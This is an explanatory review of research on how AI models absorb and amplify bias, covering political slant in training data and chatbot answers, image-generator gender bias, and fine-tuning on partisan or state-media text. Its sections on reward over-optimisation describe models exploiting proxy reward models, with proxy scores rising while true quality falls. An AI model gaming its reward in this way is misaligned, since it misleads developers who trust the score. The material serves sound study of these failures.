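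Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, created an artificial bias so they could control its strength. They divided images of clothing, animals and other objects into two arbitrary classes, then turned some images into negatives. At one setting, 20% of the first class and 80% of the second were negatives. A model could then predict the class from whether the image was a negative, without identifying the object.

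Models did not amplify this bias when the training data had none, and could not amplify it when inversion revealed the class perfectly. Between these extremes, they consistently amplified it, usually by more when the bias in the data was stronger. Models that were too small amplified it most, probably because they relied on the feature that was easiest to recognise. Amplification fell as models grew, then rose again in the largest ones. Early in training, models amplified the bias heavily when inversion was easier to recognise than the class, and weakened it when the class was easier.

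Scarce training examples are another cause of amplification. In a study of automated marking, Wang and colleagues trained the language model BERT on school science answers. Top-scoring answers from pupils still learning English made up less than 1% of the total, so errors on them added very little to the average penalty that training minimises. On all five test questions, the model widened the gap in top marks between these pupils and the others by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or 3.4% to 9.0% of the gap already in the data. The team had used only 1% of the available training answers, to imitate a test with few of them. Ordinary training produced this amplification, but it is far smaller than the jump from 66% to 84% for cooks.

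### Political documents and political answers

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Tanise Ceron and colleagues compared three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, with their training text. They chose these models because their training sets are public and do not overlap. They sampled documents at random, excluding collections of code and mathematics, and used two other language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

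| Text | Used for | Documents sampled | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio | Left share of partisan documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 64% |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 62% |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 69% |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 72% |
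| Fine-tuning examples | OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 86% |
| Preference pairs | OLMo 3, DPO | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 82% |

The real imbalance is probably larger, because the two models were worse at recognising left-leaning text. On news articles that people had already labelled, they recognised 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and they often labelled the ones they missed as neutral. A separate check that did not rely on the models also found an imbalance toward the left. In the three collections that record web addresses, 80% to 86% of the documents from news outlets with a known lean came from left-leaning outlets.

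A left–right label does not tell a reader which policies a document supports. Ceron and colleagues therefore scored the text on eight issues: environmental protection, social welfare, a liberal society, an open foreign policy, free-market economics, law and order, restrictive public finances and restrictive migration. On each issue, a collection's stance is

(supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting documents + opposing documents).

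In the RefinedWeb sample, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, giving a score of (839 − 217)/(839 + 217), or 0.59. The score would be 1 if every document with a position were in favour, and −1 if every one were against.

To measure the models' stances, the team used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. One of them proposes free childcare for at least three days a week. They put each statement in six wordings, including a negation and a reversal, combined these with 12 sets of instructions, and collected 30 answers to each combination at temperature 1. This makes 2,160 answers per statement. A model's stance on an issue is

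the average, over the issue's statements, of a × r.

Here r is the model's response, from −1 for disagreement to 1 for agreement, and a is 1 if agreeing with the statement supports the policy and −1 if agreeing opposes the policy. Using several wordings guards against a model's tendency to agree with anything, and sampling at temperature 1 avoids the sharpening that a low temperature would cause.

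The models' stances correlated strongly with those in their training text, with an average coefficient of 0.88 across seven pairings of a model with a text collection. (A coefficient of 1 means the two sets of scores fit a rising straight line perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.) For OLMo 3, the coefficient was 0.92 with Dolma 3 and 0.91 with Dolmino 3 after pretraining, 0.96 with the fine-tuning examples after fine-tuning, and 0.93 with the preference pairs after DPO. It was 0.88 for Falcon 2. For Pythia it was only 0.66, which was not statistically significant, because the model often failed to give a valid answer.

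### What the correlation leaves out

Correlation is unaffected by scale. RefinedWeb scored 0.59 on environmental protection, 0.36 on social welfare and −0.49 on free-market economics. The correlation would be exactly 1 if Falcon 2's scores were all half those of its training text, and also if they were all one and a half times as large. A high correlation therefore doesn't show whether the model weakens, matches or amplifies the stances in its training text.

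It also doesn't show that a model followed its own training text in particular. The four pretraining collections have very similar stances, with an average correlation of 0.96. Falcon 2's training text, RefinedWeb, correlates at 0.997 with The Pile, which Pythia was trained on. Falcon 2's coefficient with The Pile must therefore be between 0.84 and 0.91, about as good a fit as with its own text.

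Each coefficient is also calculated from only eight issues. The 95% confidence interval for OLMo 3 runs from 0.59 to 0.98 with Dolmino 3 and from 0.80 to 0.99 with the fine-tuning examples. These intervals overlap too much to show that the model follows one dataset more closely than the other.

Detecting amplification requires comparing the size of the stances in the model and its training data. Ceron and colleagues chart the two sets of scores in separate panels but do not report a slope or a difference between them. Their description of the charts and their document counts allow a rough comparison for Pythia. In The Pile, documents opposing restrictive public finances outnumber supporting ones by 1,046 to 378, a stance of −0.47, while Pythia was close to neutral. The Pile leans slightly against restrictive migration (−0.07), while Pythia leaned slightly in favour. Pythia therefore did not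 amplify the data's stance on either issue.

This is weak evidence that pretraining dilutes a slant, because models that have only been pretrained often answer inconsistently, which pulls their average towards zero whatever they have learned. Falcon 2 and the pretrained OLMo 3 each had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight issues.

Even exact figures would be hard to compare, because the two scales measure different things. A score of 0.5 for a document collection means that 75% of the documents taking a position support the policy. A model's score depends on which statements it had to judge. For example, someone who opposes a larger welfare state might still accept free childcare three days a week. The collection's score also leaves out neutral documents, which may make up most web text about a policy.

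As with the city's chatbot, the result depends on which training text is the baseline. The fine-tuning examples contain less political text than the web collections, but their political text is more one-sided, with significantly stronger stances on five of the eight issues. If 80% of OLMo 3's partisan answers leaned left, that share would be 16 points above the 64% in Dolma 3 but 6 points below the 86% in the fine-tuning examples. Finding that chatbots are more slanted than the web therefore does not show that training distorted anything, since the model may have learned its slant from the more slanted fine-tuning examples.

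The 82% for the preference pairs is harder to use as a baseline. If both answers in a pair lean left equally, the pair counts as left-leaning text but does not train the model to move left.

Ceron and colleagues caution that their correlations between the training data and the models do not show cause. Only experiments that alter the training text can test whether changing the data would change the models in proportion.

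### Supreme Court cases

In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Shanshan Xu and colleagues compared models' political leanings with those of pretraining text and with public opinion in surveys. They took 32 US Supreme Court cases, on disputes such as abortion and voting rights, and searched the pretraining text for documents containing terms related to the cases. The models' leanings strongly reflected those of the documents but did not correlate strongly with the surveys.

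Unlike in the eight-issue study, a rival baseline here could have fitted the models and did not, which makes it less likely that models simply pick up the general climate of opinion. The result still concerns only how well the leanings agree, though, and a model can agree with its training text on every case while taking each side more firmly than the text does.

### An audit that found reversals

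*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) appears to contradict all this. Soetan tested a 2019 medical language model trained on hospital notes about more than 40,000 patients. Of 32 statistically significant associations between a patient group and a word, 21 (65.6%) ran in the opposite direction to the notes. For Black patients, 12 of 15 did. Soetan concludes that the model generated most of its bias itself.

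ClinicalBERT fills in a missing word using the text on both sides, rather than writing replies. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, changed the patient's description in each to cover eight combinations of race and gender, and recorded how the probability of particular words changed. For example, the word "refused" appeared 15.38 times per 10,000 tokens in notes about Black patients and 7.75 times in notes about white patients. Yet the model gave it a lower probability when the sentence described a Black woman than when it described a white man.

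Soetan calls such a result bias amplification, but by the usual definition it is the opposite. The notes associate refusal with Black patients, and the model reversed that association. The 65.6% is the rate of such reversals. The 11 associations that agreed with the notes could include real amplification, but the audit compares only the direction of each difference, not its size, so the rate of amplification is unknown.

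The evidence for reversal has problems too. The audit's tables list only 17 of the 32 associations. Of these, 13 contradict the word frequencies for the patient's race and three agree with them. The remaining one concerns white women and cannot be checked, because the frequencies are not split by gender. Five of the 13 contradictions depend on small differences, such as 5.38 versus 5.17 occurrences of "agreed" per 10,000 tokens.

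Some frequencies also seem to come from very little text. Every figure for Asian patients is either zero or a multiple of about 4.76. If these are rates per 10,000 tokens, as the audit labels them, the pattern suggests a sample of only about 2,100 tokens, where a single occurrence would raise a rate from zero to 4.76.

A more basic difficulty is that the audit sorted notes by the race recorded in a separate hospital database, but ClinicalBERT's training on the notes used only their text. The model could not have learned to connect "refused" with Black patients from a note that did not mention that the patient was Black. Soetan acknowledges that descriptions of race may be rare in the notes and that the word counts ignore context. ClinicalBERT also began as BERT, which had already been trained on other text, so an association that contradicts the hospital notes may come from that earlier training.

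Soetan does not claim that the result extends to other models. ClinicalBERT was not trained on human preferences and does a different task from a chatbot, so the audit provides little evidence about political slant in current systems. But it shows that a comparison can easily go wrong when the data and the test describe people in different ways.

### Mismatched prompts and captions

The same problem can create the appearance of amplification. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion, a model that draws pictures from written descriptions. They asked it for pictures of people in 62 occupations and compared the share of women with the share in training pictures whose captions named the same occupation. They measured how much further the output was from an even split:

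|% women in output − 50| − |% women in training pictures − 50|.

Women were 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those in the generated pictures. These shares are 25 and 40 points below an even split, so bias appears to be amplified by 15 points. But many of the training captions specified the person's gender, whereas the researchers' prompts did not. Among training pictures whose captions did not specify gender, 10% of the engineers were women, the same as in the generated pictures, so the amplification relative to this baseline is zero.

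People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions specified it for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Counting every caption therefore makes the training data look more balanced than the captions that, like the plain request "a mechanic", don't mention gender. Some words also had different meanings in the captions and in the model's images. "President" in a caption could mean the head of a company or a basketball team, while the model mostly drew heads of state.

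The team repeated the comparison with increasingly similar text on the two sides. The results below are averages across occupations and prompts.

| Comparison | Apparent amplification |
|---|---|
| Prompts against any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Prompts against captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Prompts against the most similar captions | 6.76 points |
| Prompts against similar captions without gender words | 4.35 points |
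| Captions as prompts, compared with their own pictures | 0.68 points |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification disappeared once the captions resembled the prompts. The last figure is a lower limit, because most of the captions specified a gender and the model nearly always drew it. For captions that left gender out, the figure was 2.05 points. Seshadri and colleagues also excluded occupations in which the majority gender switched between the data and the output, so their averages leave out reversals.

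Some amplification therefore remains, and its size depends on the wording of the prompt. In the closest comparison between prompts and captions, it was 1.11 points when the prompt asked for "a photo of the face of" a person in each job and 8.72 points when it asked for "a portrait photo of" one.

The objection applies to political text. Essays, news reports and arguments are very different from replies to a voting website's statements. People who write at length about migration may lean differently from people who answer a one-line question about it, and the web contains both. If a model's short answers are more one-sided than the web as a whole, it may be copying the short answers it learned from rather than amplifying a slant. The mismatch could also hide amplification if the short answers in the training text were more balanced than the essays.

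### Building a fair comparison

For language models, the closest equivalent of using captions as prompts is to give the model the beginnings of real passages. In the road-charge example, a researcher could collect passages from the same sources as the pretraining text but keep them out of training, so the model can't have memorised them. The researcher would cut each passage just before the writer gives a verdict and let the pretrained model continue it. If 60% of the real endings favour the charge and 75% of the model's endings do, the model has amplified the lean by 15 percentage points in matching contexts. The researcher would need to count separately any passages whose openings already reveal the verdict, because they make it too easy for the model to match the real endings, as captions with gender words did.

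The researcher has to label both sets of endings with the same method, and that method's errors cancel only if they are equally common on human and machine text. For a fine-tuned model, the researcher would repeat the test with questions like those in the fine-tuning examples and use those examples as the baseline. The portrait result shows that each test needs several wordings. It should also cover several training runs where possible, because Wang and Russakovsky found that equally accurate models can differ considerably in bias.

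Output settings can also affect whether a model amplifies bias. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, varied only how trained image models generated pictures, without changing the models themselves. One setting controls how strongly the picture has to follow the request. At low values with few generation steps, the output was less biased than the training data, and at high values it was more biased. When they asked a version of Stable Diffusion for portraits of lawyers, changing only the number of steps made the share of men vary between 94.9% and 98.7%.

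Temperature plays a similar role in text. Sampling at temperature 1 tests what the model has learned, while sampling at a public chatbot's setting tests what its users see. If amplification appears only at the chatbot's setting, the developer can reduce it by changing the temperature, without retraining the model.

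## Experiments that optimise against a learned reward

The formulas for reward training assume accurate scores, but real reward models make mistakes that training can exploit. To measure how much this harms the answers, an experimenter needs people to rate them at every stage of training, which takes far more ratings than most teams can afford.

### A reward model in place of the human raters

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human labellers by using a reward model instead. It had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and they treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one it scored higher. They used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against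 a proxy and used the gold model only to check the results.

They used both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. Under both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell.

One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When the language model made ten attempts, the proxy's top-scoring answer was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred attempts, it was an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score (0.90 against 0.23) but a gold score of −0.34. Single questions do not follow the trend neatly, though. With 30,000 attempts, the top-scoring answer was about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model rated this above the sponge, which is a reminder that it is also only a stand-in for human judgement.

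### The two curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and its starting model. If the starting model's gold score is zero, the average gold score R follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

The number α describes the initial gain, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers the score. Each method has its own values. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β).

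In best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of attempts. The table uses invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2.

| Attempts (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | about 1 | about 1 | 0.6 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.6 |

Increasing the number of attempts from 6 to 147 improves the answers, but increasing it to 22,000 cancels that improvement. A developer who saw only the proxy score would think the answers had improved throughout. At d = 4, the answers would be no better than the starting model's.

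The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and declines more slowly than the best-of-n curve. It returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-n. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence for the same improvement. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation between methods.

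The team chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 attempts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails when d is very small.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may reward extra length well past the point where it helps. Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score on average, so the average gold score rises more slowly but doesn't fall. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Making the language model larger did not make over-optimisation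 worse, since models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same divergence.

### Penalties, early stopping and fresh comparisons

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, then tested several penalty weights. At a given KL divergence, a penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. It only made the model converge sooner, which had the same effect as stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

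Both remedies work only if the developer knows roughly where the peak is. The proxy score does not show this, so someone has to judge sample answers during training.

Developers can also collect new comparisons of the current model's answers and train a new proxy on them. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add across rounds, splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds raises the gold score by βd ln k. With β = 0.2 and d = 3, four rounds would add 0.83. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down when the rounds become too short. New comparisons mainly help with unfamiliar answers, and the formula predicts no reduction in the loss from random error.

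### The same rise and fall without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that over-optimisation happens with DPO even though it has no separate reward model to exploit (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*). They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven KL weights for each method and used GPT-4 to judge how often a model's summary was better than the one in the dataset.

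Under all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Models with a weak penalty often performed best after only a quarter of the training data. IPO was the least affected. The smallest models began to decline almost immediately.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of KL divergence, which is the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. These results therefore support the rise and fall but do not show which formula describes it.

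Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that comparisons don't fully determine the model's probabilities. Suppose one rater prefers an answer supporting a road charge, another prefers an answer opposing it, and the starting model gives both the same probability. DPO's training penalty is lowest whenever the two probabilities remain equal, whether they are 50% each or both almost zero, with nearly all the probability on a third answer that no rater saw. In a small simulation, all three methods moved probability to sequences absent from the data.

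Rafailov and colleagues also tested how well an answer's length predicted the change in its probability during training. Length explained more of the change in smaller models and in models that the penalty kept closer to their starting point. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to change, relies more on simple features. A partisan slogan could be such a feature, but they did not test political text.

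Correcting for length changed the results at each divergence but did not remove the decline, and may have made it worse. Training statistics gave no useful warning of the decline. Among models of the same size, those that ranked the comparison pairs more accurately did not write noticeably better summaries. Developers therefore have to examine the summaries themselves to decide when to stop optimising.

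### How hard a given amount of data lets one push

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but not according to any clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable improvement in gold score grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Their proof treats the true quality of each possible answer as a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A model that stays within divergence K of its starting point can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K). The amount of data sets a second limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the quality of any others. If a fraction p of all answers suits a particular prompt, the comparisons cover at most about 2pM suitable ones on average. Picking the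 best of these raises quality by at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). The smaller of the two limits applies.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For each of 128 test prompts, they generated 8,192 answers, then either selected the best of n or reweighted them with the exponential tilt. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

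Plain log M explained 99.0%, and it did slightly better than √log M when Aouad and colleagues added realistic noise that changed a third of the labels. The evidence that gains grow very slowly is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the square root, although tests with the larger proxies favoured the square root. The researchers did not train a language model on the rewards or use human raters.

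The formula implies that K should grow as log(pM). A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation with no prospect of a better result. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies only ln 2, or about 0.69, more divergence. In best-of-n selection, where the divergence is close to ln n − 1, that means roughly doubling the number of attempts.

Buying more data to allow stronger optimisation soon becomes expensive. If the fitted curve held beyond the range tested, repeating the improvement gained by going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

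The factor p matters for contested topics because general preference data may contain few comparisons about any one of them. Suppose only 300 of 300,000 comparisons help a reward model judge answers about road charges. The natural logarithm of 300 is 5.7, and that of 300,000 is 12.6. As a rough guide, a KL limit suited to the full dataset would therefore be more than twice as high as the road-charge comparisons could support. The formula gives growth rates, not exact limits, so a developer would still have to test each topic to find its peak.

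### What the curves assume about slant

All of these curves measure the general quality of answers, not slant. Applying them to slant requires three assumptions. Some true goal, such as residents' results in the quiz about the city's road charge, must serve as the gold score. The reward must track that goal at first and then become less reliable as the answers change. Slant must also keep pace with the model's overall KL divergence as it shifts.

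The last assumption is doubtful. A model can lose a 40% minority view completely at a divergence of only 0.51, while quality in the worked example peaks at a divergence of 4, so the view could disappear while general quality was still improving.

A slant can also persist or grow as answer quality falls. The theorem by Shapira and colleagues implies that training can strengthen a trait the reward favours whether or not that trait improves answers. The curves therefore give good reason to distrust a rising reward score, but they cannot show when a slant becomes too strong, because that depends on which traits the reward model favours.

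### Length, lists and bold text

Formatting is easier to count than slant, so it gives a clear test of whether a reward model's biases carry over to the trained model's output. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) used reward models to score five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. They paired the best and worst answers to each prompt and trained language models on these pairs with DPO. The table gives averages for Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, on a standard set of test questions. GRM and FsfairX are two small reward models.

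| Training | Length in characters | Paragraph breaks | Bold markers | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 1,323 | 7.80 | 14.8 | 0.42 |
| DPO with GRM | 1,538 | 8.62 | 21.2 | 0.50 |
| DPO with FsfairX | 1,612 | 7.85 | 18.6 | 0.24 |
| GRM with a length penalty | 1,194 | 7.64 | 18.3 | 0.66 |
| GRM with edited neurons | 1,511 | 7.85 | 20.1 | 0.49 |

Training with GRM made the answers 16% longer and increased the bold markers by 43%. Training with FsfairX also increased both, but it barely changed the number of paragraphs and nearly halved the exclamation marks. The preference pairs did not always predict the direction of a change. Exclamation marks became rarer even though FsfairX's chosen answers had more of them than the rejected answers in 52% of the pairs where the counts differed.

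Penalising length overcorrected, leaving the answers shorter than before DPO, and also increased exclamation marks. Shinoda and colleagues propose a narrower repair. They find the neurons in the reward model whose activity follows features such as length, and hold their activity at typical values. This avoided the overcorrection mainly because it corrected much less. With GRM, it removed nearly all of the increase in paragraphs but only about an eighth of the increase in length, and with FsfairX it changed almost nothing.

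These results compare models before and after training, but they do not show what people would have preferred. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared preference models' choices with people's for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. They rewrote answers to strengthen one feature at a time, changing the rest as little as possible. For each feature, three human raters judged each of 100 pairs. Across the features, the preference models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The features had a weak negative correlation with human choices (−0.12) but a positive one with a reward model's choices (+0.36).

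The reward models chose lists much more often than the original raters had, but about as often as the new raters did. When only one answer in a training pair used a list, the original raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, whereas the models chose the list version in 89.5% of the rewritten pairs. The training pairs differed in many other ways, which may have hidden how much people like lists. Jargon is a clearer case of distortion. The original raters had chosen the answer with more jargon in only 54.4% of the training pairs that differed in jargon, and the models disagreed with the new raters on more than half of the rewritten pairs.

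As a remedy, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the worse answer had the unwanted feature. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. The reward models had not favoured either of these two features more than people did, so the extra training made them favour both too little. A developer should therefore compare a reward model's preferences with human choices before trying to correct them.

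### Political leanings in reward models

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested reward models for political lean. They used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, matched by topic and as similar as possible in style and length. Three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

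The team then trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets, including science questions and everyday facts, and three sizes of Pythia. In 11 of the 12 combinations, left-leaning statements still scored higher, and the gap usually grew with the size of the model. The training data contained little political material, and the team had removed what they found. Wording did not explain most of the lean either, since a simple model based only on short sequences of words reproduced the pattern on just one of the four datasets.

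A reward for truth should favour one side wherever that side's statements are more accurate, as may be the case on climate change. Differences in accuracy cannot fully explain the political lean of the truth-trained models, because they leaned furthest left on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values. They leaned right on taxation and the death penalty.

Fulay and colleagues scored statements but did not train a language model on the rewards. The exponential-tilt formula gives an estimate of what such training might do. If left-leaning answers scored 0.05 higher than right-leaning ones, a typical gap for the truth-trained models, an even split between them would become 62% left-leaning at a KL weight of 0.1 and 99% at 0.01. This assumes the gap is the same for full answers as for single statements.

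Not all reward models simply lean left. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) turned the scores of seven reward models into probabilities for the answers to US opinion surveys. These probabilities were closest to the opinions of people from the South and people with less formal education, and further from those of people with more extreme ideologies. The method could partly explain this, because a reward model that gives all the options similar scores will produce nearly even probabilities, which best match whichever groups are most divided.

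An average can also hide leanings that cancel out. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, a 2026 study of 27 reward models, found that leading models favoured sentences that contradicted stereotypes about race and religion but favoured stereotypes about gender and profession, so their overall bias scores were close to zero. A single left–right score could hide a left lean on unions and a right lean on taxes in the same way.

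### Leanings inherited from the base model

Fulay and colleagues left open where the political lean came from. One possible source is the language model on which the reward model is built. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. Each model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what is "the greatest thing ever". Llama-based models tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and Gemma-based models to words about love and relationships.

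The team then trained their own reward models on both base models, with identical data and settings. In a run with 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped shrinking. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Even with that many comparisons, reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from the others.

Achievement and relationships are not political sides, so these experiments do not directly explain the left lean. Fulay and colleagues built all their truth-trained models on Pythia, so they could not separate the effect of the base model from that of the training data. Repeating their training on several base models would separate the two effects.

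If the starting model and the reward model are built from the same base model, a bias in that base can affect the result through both. Christian and colleagues point out that adjusting the KL penalty addresses only the bias that comes through the starting model.

Inheritance also limits the benefit of ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models. Aouad and colleagues credit earlier work on ensembles with reducing over-optimisation. Combining scores helps when the models make different mistakes, because an answer that one model overrates will often get a lower score from another, but it does little about a lean that all the models share. All three public reward models in Fulay and colleagues' test leaned left, so their average would have leaned left too. Elle also found that different reward models ranked demographic groups in a fairly similar order, with an average rank correlation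 of 0.67.

### Preference training and political output

Tests of finished language models offer some evidence on whether these leanings reach users. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that pretrained models' policy recommendations for the United States leaned left, and that conversational models' recommendations generally leaned further left. Preference training could have caused the difference, but so could supervised fine-tuning on one-sided examples.

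*The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares a pretrained model with a version that differs only in having had preference training. It concludes that the training provides only "shallow alignment" and leaves the partisan structure inside the model intact. More neutral answers after preference training are therefore weak evidence that the underlying lean has gone.

Developers can also reward political balance directly, but this creates a new score that a model can over-optimise. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses a language model to compare each answer with a left-wing and a right-wing version and place it on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is balanced. An evasive answer could also score 3, so the judging model gives up to two more points for answering the question and reaching a real conclusion. The midpoint still depends on the two comparison answers. If the left-wing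 version is mild and the right-wing version extreme, an answer halfway between them will lean right.

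## Experiments that train models on slanted or self-generated text

Experimenters can test whether a model's lean changes in proportion to the slant of its training text by choosing that slant themselves. The most informative design would train several copies of one model on the same number of examples about a road charge, with 50% of the examples favouring the charge in the first copy's training text, 60% in the second's, and so on. If the favourable share of the answers rose by ten points for each ten-point rise in the text, the models would be reproducing the change exactly. A rise of fifteen points would mean that training amplified the change, and a rise of five would mean that training weakened it.

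Few experiments work this way. Most use a single dose, often of text that all takes one side. Training on such text can show that a model shifts toward that side, but not that it takes that side in a larger share of its outputs than the training text did, because that share was already 100%.

### Fine-tuning on one side's text

*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) describes three fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5. RightWingGPT was trained on 31,848 pieces of right-leaning text totalling 6.8 million tokens, LeftWingGPT on left-leaning material, and DepolarizingGPT on answers that try to integrate both sides. On four political orientation tests, RightWingGPT moved right, LeftWingGPT moved left and DepolarizingGPT ended up closer to the centre.

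*PoliTune* (2024) used pairs of preferred and rejected answers for training. For the right-leaning set, a language model told to support the Democratic Party wrote the rejected answers. After training on this set, Mistral-7B moved to the right, both in GPT-4's ratings of its answers and on the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on political scales.

These experiments show that a developer can choose the direction of a model's slant. They don't show how the size of that slant relates to the slant in the training text, because the model is scored on a questionnaire and the text has no equivalent score.

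He, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing Political Bias Allows Language Models Anticipate Partisan Reactions to Controversies*, compared a model's output with real partisan text. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 4.7 million tweets from liberals and as many from conservatives, each labelled with its side. They then had the model write 1,000 tweets from each side on various issues, and used KL divergence to compare the mix of positive, neutral and negative stances with the mix in real tweets.

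Fine-tuning brought the model closer to both sides' real tweets on the origins of Covid and on masks, where the divergence from liberals' tweets fell from 0.16 to 0.03. On lockdowns, the model moved closer to conservatives' tweets but further from liberals'. Across all the issues, however, He and colleagues judge that the original model was generally closer to the real stances.

KL divergence also doesn't show whether a model understates or exaggerates a side's views. If 70% of one side's real tweets oppose a policy, a model that opposes it 60% of the time scores 0.023, almost the same as the 0.026 for a model that opposes it 80% of the time. The team's other measure records only whether the model puts the correct side ahead on each stance, so it can't detect exaggeration either.

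### State media in varying amounts

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) further pretrained Llama 2 13B, an open model, on varying amounts of slanted text from Chinese state media. After only 6,400 documents, it gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese.

The documents in this run were government-scripted news articles. For comparison, Waight and colleagues trained the model on unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched by topic and date, and on random Chinese web documents. Both comparison sets made the answers more favourable, but the scripted articles had the strongest effect. Some of the shift therefore came from training on Chinese text of any kind, and the scripted wording added to it.

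With 64,000 training documents, the models clearly differed in some answers. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the model trained on scripted news said it was a democracy, while the model trained on web documents called it an autocratic state, as the original model had.

The 80% figure measures how often the new answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a tiny shift on every question would score 100%. The results therefore don't show whether the lean grew in proportion to the number of documents.

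Scripted text was also far more concentrated in the experiment than on the web. Every document added in the main run was scripted, whereas 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a large public web collection shared long passages with state-coordinated media. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was 3% to 24%. Waight and colleagues caution that they cannot know how closely their experiment resembles the training of commercial models.

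### Spreading wider and leaning harder

The scripted articles also changed answers in other languages, so a slant can reach people who cannot read the text it came from. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. Answers in English shifted too.

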